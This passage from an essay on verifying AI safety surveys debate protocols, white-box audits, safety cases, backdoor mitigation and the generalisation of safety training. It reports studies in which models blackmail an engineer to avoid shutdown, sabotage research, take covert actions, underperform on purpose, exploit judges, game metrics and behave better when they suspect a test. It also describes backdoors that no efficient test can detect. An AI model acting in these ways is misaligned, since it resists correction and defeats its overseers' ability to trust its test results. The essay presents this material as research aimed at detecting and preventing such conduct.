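*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies something closer to a safety audit, such as measuring how often a model gives harmful answers. Suppose a developer says the rate is 20%, and an auditor wants to confirm this to within one percentage point. Alone, the auditor would have to judge roughly 10,000 answers. With the developer's help, the auditor can collect 10,000 fresh conversations, have the developer judge them all, and recheck 300 at random. To shift the rate by a full point, the developer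 would have to misreport at least 100 of the 10,000, and the auditor would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of those.

The saving disappears when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is one in a million and the developer claims there are none, only one verdict in a million has to be false. By the rule of three, the auditor would need about three million checks to have a 95% chance of catching a false one.

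If the auditor and the developer honestly disagree about 1% of answers, Couteau and colleagues' method can confirm the rate only to within a margin of more than two percentage points. The method also assumes that the developer can't change the model after seeing the test conversations. The auditor has to collect those conversations from real use, unless both sides accept artificial ones from a public generator. In that case, the result applies to real use only if the artificial conversations resemble it.

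Cryptographers can also prove that a developer ran a stated training program on stated data. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026), in *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, point out that a model from a correctly executed run isn't necessarily accurate, robust or aligned. Such a proof would stop a developer from lying about how it made the model, but it wouldn't help if the stated program produces unsafe models.

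### Models that prove their answers

Instead of checking the model, a verifier can check each answer. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained small language models to work like certifying algorithms. The task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair of numbers −1 and 3, because

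84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6.

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left-hand side, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The verifier checks the sum and confirms that 6 divides both numbers.

A model with no training in proofs got 99.8% of the answers right. A model trained on example proofs gave a correct answer with a valid proof 60.3% of the time. Further training that rewarded proofs the verifier accepted raised this to 78.3%. Showing the model the intermediate steps of the calculation gave 96%.

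For a user who can't tolerate a mistake, the 96% may be more useful than the 99.8%, because the user knows which answers have a proof. The verifier rejects every wrong answer, whatever model produced it. But each proof covers only one answer to one question, and only in tasks for which someone has written a reliable verifier.

### Letting two AIs argue

For most questions, nobody can write such a verifier, and people have to judge the answer. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue about the answer in front of a human judge. Each attacks the weakest part of the other's case, until the judge has only one small point to settle. The paper proves that debate can answer all the questions that interactive proofs can. Unlike the proof of IP = PSPACE, this proof still works when the answer depends on human judgment.

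The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters run into obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater makes a long case containing a mistake the opponent can't find. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that avoids this problem for some claims.

Suppose Alice, one of the AIs, claims that most of the 99 papers on a subject support some method, and says that 66 of them do. If most of the papers don't support it, at most 49 do, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob, the other AI, can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a one in four chance of finding a false statement. The debate then turns to that paper, and Alice has to break her claim about it into parts in the same way.

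After five such rounds, Bob has at least a one in 1,024 chance of having reached a false statement that a person can judge directly. About 3,000 debates would give a 95% chance of exposing Alice, whereas checking every branch would mean examining almost ten billion statements.

If Alice had said that exactly 50 papers support the method, a single error would overturn her claim, and Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol lets Bob win by showing that her argument is this fragile. Li and colleagues prove that, under this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box.

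Chen and colleagues don't use the second AI, because they doubt that developers can count on having two equally able systems, one of them truthful. But their method also needs an argument that still holds if a few judgments are wrong, unless the black box has a simple algebraic structure. Without a condition like these, the verifier may have to check every judgment.

Safety on every input is the opposite kind of claim, since a single bad output makes it false. If Alice argued for it by going through the inputs one at a time, Bob could object that the argument is fragile, and would win even if the model were safe. Alice would need an argument that can tolerate some errors, for example that several independent safeguards would all have to fail at once to let a bad output through. Debate is better suited to checking a single answer or plan, and even then it establishes only what people would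 conclude about the last small point in the debate. If people consistently get such points wrong, the dishonest debater can win.

Experiments on debate have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) states its finding in its title, while *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging about weak judges. The first paper also reviews earlier experiments. In one, human debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, and their debates helped judges more than a single adviser did. In another, AI debaters trained with a weaker AI as judge got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

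*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found less of this kind of exploitation with debate than with ordinary training on an AI judge's scores, so debate may well improve on current training methods. A harder problem is that judges may fall behind the systems they oversee. In a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, the overseer did best at debate, but did worse at all four as the system it oversaw got stronger.

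### Is it enough to see inside?

So far, the verifier has looked only at a model's outputs. An auditor with white-box access can also look at how the model produces them. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, a post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), asks whether this access is always enough to tell a good reason for an output from a bad one.

Suppose an AI predicts what security cameras will show, and people use it to choose plans that lead to footage of everyone safe. A plan could produce that footage by keeping everyone safe or by tampering with the cameras. The AI would predict the same footage in both cases, but its internal computations ought to differ.

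ARC's best example of a hard case is Fermat's test for prime numbers. To test n, we raise a smaller number a to the power n and divide the result by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Primes pass for every a, and nearly all other numbers fail for most a. But a few, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, pass for every a because of a coincidence. Subtracting 1 from each prime factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 561 − 1 = 560. A number can therefore pass for two different reasons, and repeating the test doesn't show which one applies.

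In this case, there is a better test. If n is prime, the only numbers below n whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. The test looks for other numbers that do this. For 561, one such number is 67, since 67<sup>2</sup> = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 isn't prime. Mathematicians didn't have a test like this until the 1970s. Training could similarly produce an AI that predicts what the cameras will show before anyone has a method to find out whether it is predicting real safety or tampering with the cameras.

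The post's author didn't know of any clear example where two distinct mechanisms can't be told apart efficiently, but put the chance of a general theorem that would rule out hidden tampering at only about 20%. If there is no efficient way to tell two mechanisms apart, neither having all the weights nor understanding the model well helps. This is a worst-case concern, and real models may be easier to check.

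Even a successful inspection might not persuade anyone. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that decision-makers are unlikely to take drastic action if the only evidence is a detector flagging suspicious internal activity, with no example of the model doing something bad. White-box tools would still be valuable for finding an input that makes the model misbehave, since anyone can check the result by running the model on that input.

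Apollo Research thinks that outside auditors need much more access than they usually get, because evaluation awareness distorts black-box tests. Its paper *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment on OpenAI's model o3 that auditors can run only if they can edit the model's reasoning. Removing the model's reasoning about being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

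Reading the reasoning isn't enough either. Anthropic found unspoken signs of awareness in Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. Apollo wants auditors to have at least:

- the model's raw reasoning and internal activity;
- permission to train the model further;
- versions of the model with fewer safeguards;
- any tools the developer has for suppressing evaluation awareness, and any other access its own evaluators used.

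Apollo audits models, so it has an interest in auditors getting more access, but the o3 experiment is a strong argument for giving it to them. Even so, more access doesn't guarantee a successful audit. In AuditBench, white-box tools barely helped on the models that were hardest to audit.

### Safety cases

A developer who has no proof can still offer a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI that does research inside an AI company. It rests on four claims:

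- The AI has become good at debate.
- An AI that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- It won't become much less honest in use.
- Its work can tolerate some errors.

A safety case is an informal certificate. A proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, but only people can judge whether being good at debate implies being honest. Small doubts also add up, so someone who is 90% sure of each of the four claims should be only 66% sure that all four are true, if those doubts are independent. If the evidence for the third claim comes from tests that the AI can recognise, 90% is probably too high for that claim.

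Safety cases can also fail because the people writing them already believe the conclusion. In 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. Its writers assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. An AI developer that has already decided to release a model could easily do the same, which is a good reason to have an outsider read the case.

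### What will outside auditors be able to see?

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that they have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until a month later, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

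From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in a state law. Apollo notes that a code of practice under the EU's AI Act already counts a model's reasoning and internal activity as part of adequate access for a developer's own evaluators. Apollo wants regulators to make clear that outside evaluators need similar access.

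An audit's value will depend heavily on such details. The table compares an auditor who can only chat with a model, an auditor with everything Apollo asks for, and the developer.

| | Auditor with chat only | Auditor with Apollo's list | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Its raw reasoning and internal activity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Versions with fewer safeguards | No | Yes | Yes |
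| The training data | No | If the developer's evaluators used it | Yes |
| Earlier versions that failed tests | No | If the developer's evaluators used them | Yes |
| A proof that the model is safe | No | No | No |

The training data may have helped the successful teams in the audit game that Marks and colleagues ran. It would also help auditors to know about versions that failed the developer's tests. Suppose a developer trains 20 flawed versions of a model, and its test misses one flawed model in ten. If the results are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one version passes. An auditor who sees only that version and its test result doesn't know that others failed. Developers could easily fix this by reporting every version they tested.

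Disclosure rules can give an auditor everything the developer knows, but at present that isn't enough to show that a model is safe. Even full access wouldn't give the auditor a proof, because the developer doesn't have one.

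## Can a model be made safe without first detecting what is wrong with it?

An inspector can make the press safe without verifying its scrambled controller, by adding a switch that holds the press open whenever sensor 1 is on. This is mitigation without detection, which means changing a system so that a possible flaw does no harm, without finding out whether the flaw was there.

The switch works because everyone knows which output is dangerous. Many flaws are harder to deal with because they are wrong answers to particular inputs, and nobody can tell which answers are wrong. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can detect some hidden flaws. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a user can sometimes remove such flaws without detecting them. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no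 harm if there are none.

### An adder that is right 85% of the time

Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers from 0 to n − 1, wrapping around when a result leaves that range. It gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random, and nobody knows which. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u and runs the program three times:

1. Compute x + u.
2. Compute y − u.
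3. Add the two results, so that u cancels out.

Suppose n is 1,000 and the user wants 300 + 450. If u is 812, step 1 gives 112, step 2 gives 638, and step 3 gives 750. It hardly matters if the program always gets 300 + 450 wrong, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

All three steps are right with a chance of about 0.85<sup>3</sup>, or 61%, so a single attempt fails up to 39% of the time, which is worse than the original 15%. But rerunning the program on 300 + 450 gives the same wrong answer every time, while each new u gives another chance of a right one. The user can therefore make many attempts and take the majority answer. The table assumes the worst case, in which all the failed attempts give the same wrong answer.

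| Attempts | Uses of the program | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39% |
| 11 | 33 | 22% |
| 101 | 303 | 1% |
| 301 | 903 | 0.003% |
| 501 | 1,503 | 0.00001% |

The user never looks for the program's errors and knows no more about them at the end than at the start.

This version fails if an attacker can choose where the errors go. For example, the attacker could make the program wrong on every sum that starts with 300. This would affect only one sum in 1,000, but step 1 would fail for every u. The paper's main theorems cover such attackers.

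### What counts as removing a flaw

A mitigator, in Goldwasser and colleagues' definition, is a procedure that receives a suspect model f and random labelled examples from the real data D, and produces a cleaned model g. It is secure if, for every f with an error rate of at most ε<sub>0</sub>, two conditions hold:

- **Accuracy:** the error rate of g is at most ε<sub>1</sub>, except with negligible probability.
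- **Security:** the probabilities of getting each possible g are almost the same as in a reference distribution that depends on D but not on f.

The security condition means that a supplier can't influence which inputs the cleaned model gets wrong. If two suppliers planted completely different flaws, the user would end up with essentially the same model from both. The mitigator must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the user could discard f and start again.

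The user can check the error rate of f with a modest random sample, unless ε<sub>0</sub> is tiny, but generally has to assume that the right answers follow a pattern of a known kind.

The reference distribution could be whatever honest training would have produced. A mitigator that meets this definition protects against a dishonest supplier, but if honest training tends to produce unsafe models, the cleaned model may be unsafe too.

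### Reading an answer off a straight line

Suppose a model estimates a quantity that is a weighted sum of n measurements plus a constant, and an attacker has made the model wrong on one input. The mitigator can find the right answer by using the model's answers at two other inputs on a straight line through the suspect one. If the model's answer is 13 at 2 units from the suspect input and 16 at 3 units in the same direction, the quantity rises by 3 per unit, so the answer at the suspect input should be 7.

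The mitigator chooses the two inputs so that each looks like an ordinary random input on its own. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, both outputs are accurate at least 98% of the time. Repeating the process and taking the median removes the bad estimates. This needs no new data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n. Learning the weights from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to n.

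The drawback is that small errors grow. In a ball with 100 dimensions, only about one point in 38,000 is less than 90% of the way from the centre to the surface, so two random points are usually almost equally far from the centre. If their distances are 0.99 and 1.00, an error of 0.001 in one reading shifts the estimate at the centre by about 0.1. The theorem therefore requires the model's ordinary answers to be 20n times as precise as the answer the user wants, where n is the number of measurements. For 100 measurements, that is 2,000 times as precise. If the noise in the real data isn't malicious, a refined method reduces the growth somewhat and stops an attacker from pushing the average estimate up or down.

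The same idea works for polynomials of degree d, using d + 1 points on the line. Errors can then grow by a factor of around (nd<sup>2</sup>)<sup>d</sup>, which is 729 million for 100 measurements and degree three. The theorems for linear functions and polynomials both assume that inputs are spread evenly over a region without dents or holes.

### Cleaning a whole decision tree

For some yes-or-no rules, a mitigator can clean the whole model at once instead of correcting one answer at a time. Any rule about n on/off inputs can be written as a weighted sum of parities, where a parity records whether an even or odd number of inputs in some group are on. The theorem covers rules whose nonzero weights all have size at least τ. These include shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few inputs.

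The mitigator queries the suspect model to find which parities have large weights. It then discards the model and estimates those weights again from fresh data. An attacker whose model is accurate enough can't hide a large weight or fake one, so the list of parities is the same whatever the attacker did.

With 1,024 input variables and a tree of depth ten, known methods of learning from random examples take on the order of 10<sup>30</sup> steps. The mitigator's work grows only as a fixed power of the number of variables. But the theorem guarantees this saving only if the supplied model is wrong on no more than about one input in 38 million. By the rule of three, confirming that would take more than 110 million labelled examples without an error.

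### When mitigation costs as much as relearning

If the right answers follow no pattern, the suspect model doesn't help. Goldwasser and colleagues consider rules that give each of the 2<sup>n</sup> possible inputs a random label. A mitigator that draws k examples and queries the model on q more inputs learns the labels of at most k + q inputs and can only guess the rest. Someone without the model could do just as well by drawing 2(k + q) random examples, which on average include at least k + q different inputs. This holds even if the suspect model is perfect, as long as k and q are each at most a quarter of 2<sup>n</sup>.

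An older theorem by Vitaly Feldman implies a similar limit for rules that do have a pattern. If a mitigator has to work no matter how common or rare each input is, mitigation with queries to the model generally takes at least as many resources as learning from random examples, up to constant factors. This is why the positive results assume that all inputs are equally likely.

Where there is a suitable pattern, these theorems are the clearest theoretical support for the claim that verifying that a model is safe can be harder than making it safe. If secure digital signatures exist, any neural network could contain flaws that no efficient black-box test can detect. This includes networks meant to compute a weighted sum, even though the mitigator can avoid the flaw in that case with a small number of queries.

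Verifying the original model remains hard. Anyone who can see the mitigator can verify the repaired system by testing the model's average accuracy and reading the proof, provided they accept the assumption about the pattern.

### Spotting a trick question, or answering it

An honest developer faces a related problem when users write inputs designed to make a model fail. The developer can try to detect and refuse such inputs, or mitigate them by working out a good answer. Detecting such an input might seem easier than answering it correctly.

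Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that this intuition is mostly wrong for classifiers. Suppose a detector accepts ordinary images and labels them correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels any image within a distance ε of an ordinary one. It can be turned into a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

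1. Run the detector on the image. If it gives a label, use that.
2. If it rejects the image, search within a distance of ε/2 for an image that it accepts, and use that image's label.

The search always succeeds, because the original image is within ε/2 of the input and the detector accepts it. Any accepted image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so its label is right. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of flipped bits can correct half as many.

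Conversely, a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2 can be used to build a detector that withstands changes of up to ε. The detector rejects any image that has a differently classified image within ε/2. Network verifiers solve this problem of ruling out such a neighbour. Both constructions work without new training data, but neither is efficient in general.

Tramèr used the first construction to check the claims for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claims implied a classifier far better than any known. One detector was claimed to have 75% accuracy against attacks of a certain size, which implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against attacks half that size. The best known classifier reached 30%. Researchers have since broken many of these detectors with stronger attacks, so detection had looked easier than classification mainly because the detectors were tested against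 weak attacks.

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) proved in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* that detection and mitigation can each be efficiently converted into the other for classification tasks with no limit on how far the attacker may change an input. A developer who can detect bad inputs can flag them and give the model's own answers to the rest, which counts as mitigation under their definition. A developer who can mitigate can compare the corrected answer with the model's own and flag the input if they differ. If there is only one right answer, a difference means the model was wrong.

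### When there are many right answers

That comparison fails for generative tasks. Two good summaries of an article will almost never match word for word, so a difference between them doesn't show that either is bad. Gluch and Goldwasser used this property of generative tasks to construct one in which mitigation is possible but detection isn't.

Each question in the task has a difficulty level, and any valid answer to a question at level k is also a question at level k + √k or higher. To answer questions up to level k, a model needs a number of training examples roughly proportional to k. An attacker can therefore find a question the model can't answer by repeatedly feeding its answers back to it as new questions. For a model trained on a million examples, about 2,000 rounds are enough.

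Half of the ordinary questions are encrypted in a way that hides their level, so the attacker can disguise the hard question as one of these. No efficient detector can tell the disguised question from the ordinary ones. A mitigator doesn't need to tell them apart, because it can use on the order of 1,000 fresh examples, which the attacker hasn't seen, to answer questions slightly harder than the model can answer.

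Gluch and Goldwasser have since revised and retitled the paper. The current version looks at computing power instead of the number of examples and proves two main results:

- Every learnable classification task has either a defence or an attack that fools every defender of a certain size, once the stronger side has roughly the square of the other side's resources.
- For one generative task, an attacker can defeat any sufficiently cheap published model that commits in advance to its answers and its rule for flagging inputs. A defender that computes after seeing the question can answer it, at a cost of about the square root of the training budget.

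The defender in the second result doesn't reuse the published model, so the approach is closer to getting the answer from another system than to repairing the one that failed.

Both versions prove that a developer can sometimes handle a bad input well without being able to recognise it. The proofs use a task built for the purpose, so ordinary writing or programming may not work the same way.

### When can a defender recognise the trigger?

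Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, return to the dishonest supplier but set the defender an easier task. The defender doesn't have to say whether a model is flawed in general, only whether a particular input sets off a flaw. They define this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses how inputs are distributed and an original function f from a known class.
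2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function from the class that differs from f on the trigger and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to work out which.

The trigger must be random. If the attacker could choose it, or even see it before choosing f, the "original" function could be the one with the flaw, and the defender could not tell whether a change had inserted a flaw or repaired one.

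A defender with unlimited computing power almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The defender labels random inputs with the suspect function, uses those labels to predict the correct output for the input being checked, and compares that prediction with the function's actual output. Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in ten million. With 100,000 random inputs, the prediction is wrong at most 1% of the time, and the chance that the sample includes an altered input is also about 1%. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

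Real defenders have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for every class of functions that is efficiently learnable, and for some classes that aren't. For decision trees with inputs drawn uniformly at random, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once, which is faster than learning the tree.

If attackers can obfuscate programs well enough, no efficient defence works for all circuits. Large neural networks can imitate these circuits, so no efficient defence works for all large networks either. As with network verification, this is a worst-case result. Ordinary training isn't meant to obfuscate networks, although it doesn't make them readable either.

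### What if the cryptography breaks?

Some of these results depend on cryptographic assumptions and others don't.

| Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Some flaws escape every efficient black-box test | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Mitigation for linear functions, polynomials and rules with large weights | No cryptography |
| Tramèr's equivalence of detection and classification | No cryptography |
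| A generative task with mitigation but no detection | Identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, zk-SNARKs and strongly unforgeable signatures |
| No efficient defence for circuits in general | Indistinguishability obfuscation and puncturable pseudorandom functions |

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. A zk-SNARK is a short proof that reveals only that a statement is true. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. A puncturable pseudorandom function produces random-looking values from a key, which its owner can alter to hide one of those values. The current version of Gluch and Goldwasser's paper also assumes that some computations can't be sped up by using many processors at once, and that a long computation can produce a running proof that each step was correct.

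On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so outsiders can't be sure which assumptions the weaknesses affect. But most of the assumptions in the table require only that some secure scheme exists, not that a particular one is secure. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards, which include digital signatures.

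Homomorphic encryption mostly relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The companies say the new weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices. Those papers include a quantum attack on some structured lattices, which outside cryptographers reviewed in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack is far too slow to threaten current standards. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for relying on them. Homomorphic encryption can be built on unstructured lattices, so its reliance on lattice problems looks safe for now.

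Obfuscation is more exposed because its best-supported constructions use elliptic curves, an older kind of cryptography that the post-quantum standards are meant to replace. The companies haven't said whether elliptic curves are affected. Many zk-SNARKs also use elliptic curves, but some alternatives don't.

If one of these assumptions turned out to be false, the proof that no efficient detector exists would no longer hold, but the theorems about mitigating linear functions, polynomials and decision trees would. This wouldn't by itself produce a working detector.

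### Language models have no such pattern

The self-correcting adder works because the answer to one sum can be calculated from the answers to other, random sums. Nobody knows a comparable rule for language. For example, the right reply to a request for medical advice can't be worked out from the replies to a few random requests about tax law and poetry.

Rephrasing the request several ways and taking the majority answer would not reliably protect against a malicious supplier. This approach resembles randomised smoothing, which queries an image classifier on slightly altered copies of an image. Smoothing can work well against small changes to an input, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the supplier can corrupt the model's answers on all the nearby inputs too. If a model gives dishonest advice about a certain company, it will probably do so however the user words the question. The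 adder avoids this problem because the three sums it uses don't particularly resemble the original one.

Majority voting also requires answers that can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice answers. It doesn't work on 50 different essays or 50 long sequences of actions on a company's network.

Some parts of an AI system have suitable structure. A user could apply self-correction to a network that estimates a physical quantity known to follow a simple formula, or clean a small classifier that behaves like a shallow decision tree. The behaviours that worry people most, such as sabotage or helping with weapons, don't have this structure.

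The weaker lesson of the generative example may carry over, since a developer could improve a model's replies without being able to recognise every bad request. Developers already try this when they train a model further without knowing what is wrong with it, but no theorem guarantees that this removes the flaw.

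## Can safety training succeed if nobody can measure the result?

The claim that verifying safety is harder than training a safe model assumes that developers can train one. The main argument against this assumption is that developers rely on measurements to find out which training methods work, so their training may miss whatever their tests miss:

1. Developers choose training methods by measured results.
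2. The measurements miss some unsafe models.
3. So the chosen methods are only as good as the measurements.

Nobody can work out in advance what a change to the training data will do to a model, so developers normally try many changes and keep the ones that score best. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that this works well for improving a model's abilities, because benchmarks measure roughly what developers want. For alignment, what matters is whether a model does something harmful in use, and nobody can safely test this by giving a model the chance to cause a catastrophe. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty tests, and then have to judge what a good score implies about the model's behavior in use.

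Current tests can't reliably show that a model is safe, since auditors often fail to find even flaws that researchers planted. Running more tests doesn't help much if they all miss the same unsafe models, perhaps because those models recognise when they are being tested. Bowkis and colleagues warn that misjudging how often tests miss the same models could make a safety assessment catastrophically wrong even if every study it cites is correct.

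Suppose a developer tries 20 training methods on a model that sometimes sabotages code. Two remove the tendency, three teach the model to hold back when it suspects a test, and 15 do nothing. The developer's test rules out the 15, but the other five all pass. A method picked at random from those five has a 40% chance of working, up from 10% without the test, but running the same test again won't raise it further.

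Some researchers accept the argument and want to build a better measurement first. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to track the structure a model acquires during training, use it to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and train the model to lower that estimate. This could work even if nobody had ever seen the model fail. But it needs an estimator that works on large models, and existing methods work only on tiny or untrained ones.

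### Learning more than the test covers

Step 3 is the weak point of the argument. A child who practises a few hundred sums can usually add numbers they have never been tested on. Similarly, a training method that a developer chose because it improves a few measured behaviours might also improve many unmeasured ones. The model would then be safe, although nobody could show it. So the argument fails if safety training generalises well, meaning its effects carry over to situations unlike those in the training data.

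Researchers can study this question by training a model on one kind of situation and testing it on another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using honeypots, fictional scenarios that give a model a goal and a tempting but unethical way to achieve it. In one, the model can avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer. In the others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option in 22% of runs.

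The researchers tried the obvious remedy, which was to train the model on thousands of similar scenarios in which an AI resists temptation. They also tried training it on quite different text, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice in conversation. The table gives the amount of training text in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Extra training | Tokens | Unethical choice in honeypots |
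|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better reasoning about ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest honeypot data set and used about 1/28 as much text, even though the model never had to resist a temptation in the advice data. It also did better on a broader automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on honeypots improved the honeypot results but didn't reduce misalignment on that audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider honeypot training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

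Something similar happened with two models Anthropic released. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on artificial honeypots, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Sonnet 4.5's measured misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no honeypot training. Someone who saw only the honeypot scores would have thought the two models were about equally safe.

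These results are good evidence that safety training can generalise. Sonnet 4 was also originally trained before the blackmail scenario was published, so it couldn't have recognised it from reading about it. But the researchers relied heavily on measurement. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of unethical choices was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. Both versions contained sensible ethical advice, and it would have been hard to guess from reading them that one would work so much better.

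The team tried many variants of its data sets, and the honeypot scores probably influenced which ones it kept. The broader audit is therefore the fairer test of generalisation. Even so, Kutasov and colleagues say that their methods can't rule out situations in which Opus 4.5 would choose to do something catastrophic.

### Several measurements are better than one

A method is more likely to generalise if developers choose it using several different measurements. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that looked for ways to train ten problems, including flattery, deception and made-up facts, out of small open models. For each problem, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, and a method scored zero overall unless it improved all of them. The researchers kept another benchmark hidden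 from the agents.

For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains didn't carry over. An untreated small model is a weak baseline, and the experiment covered only problems that already had good benchmarks. Still, it suggests that better measurement leads to better training methods, even for behaviour that the measurements don't cover.

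Automated research still needs careful measurement. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a set of case studies from Arcadia Impact, a researcher who knew a task well missed that an AI agent had spent some of its time gaming the metric.

Alignment training has worked less well in practice than in the best experiments. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that it "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues, who found that one kind of training generalised and another didn't. They also noticed that a model gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what it thinks itself, even after training on documents about Claude's character, and that this gap remained in Opus 4.5.

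### Fewer covert actions, more suspicion

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to train models not to take covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it, or doing badly on a test on purpose. They wrote a short set of principles against deception and collected examples of a model reasoning about them before it acted. Then they trained the model to reason this way without being shown the principles, and used reinforcement learning to strengthen the habit.

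"Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training" reports results from 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. After training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for its smaller o4-mini. If these figures reflect behaviour in real use, the training was very successful.

But some of the alignment training also at least doubled how often a model reasoned about being in an evaluation, according to Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. This happened even though the team had removed examples with such reasoning from the first stage of training. The reasoning also became more common during a separate run meant to improve a model's abilities, so alignment training isn't the only cause.

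Covert actions may therefore have fallen because the training made the models less willing to act covertly, because it made them better at noticing tests, or both. Models behave better when they notice a test, so the second change would lower the measured rate without making them safer in real use. The test results alone can't show how much each change contributed.

The experiment that edited o3's reasoning gives a rough idea of how much awareness of being tested matters. Removing the model's thoughts about being tested nearly doubled the rate of covert actions, and inserting such thoughts cut it by about a quarter. Effects of that size can't explain a 97% drop. Even if the trained model's real rate were twice the measured 0.4%, it would still be under 1%, so most of the improvement is probably real.

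This estimate assumes that awareness of a test affects the model similarly before and after training. Training could instead have taught the model to be especially careful when it suspects a test. Editing its written reasoning can't rule this out, because that doesn't remove suspicions the model never wrote down. Ruling it out would take tests that the model is equally likely to recognise before and after training. Hobbhahn worries that attempts to reduce evaluation awareness may just make it less visible.

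### Good behaviour for the right reasons

Suppose two models never blackmail anyone in tests, one because it thinks blackmail is wrong and the other because it thinks it would get caught. Their test results are identical, but only the first can be trusted when blackmail would go unnoticed.

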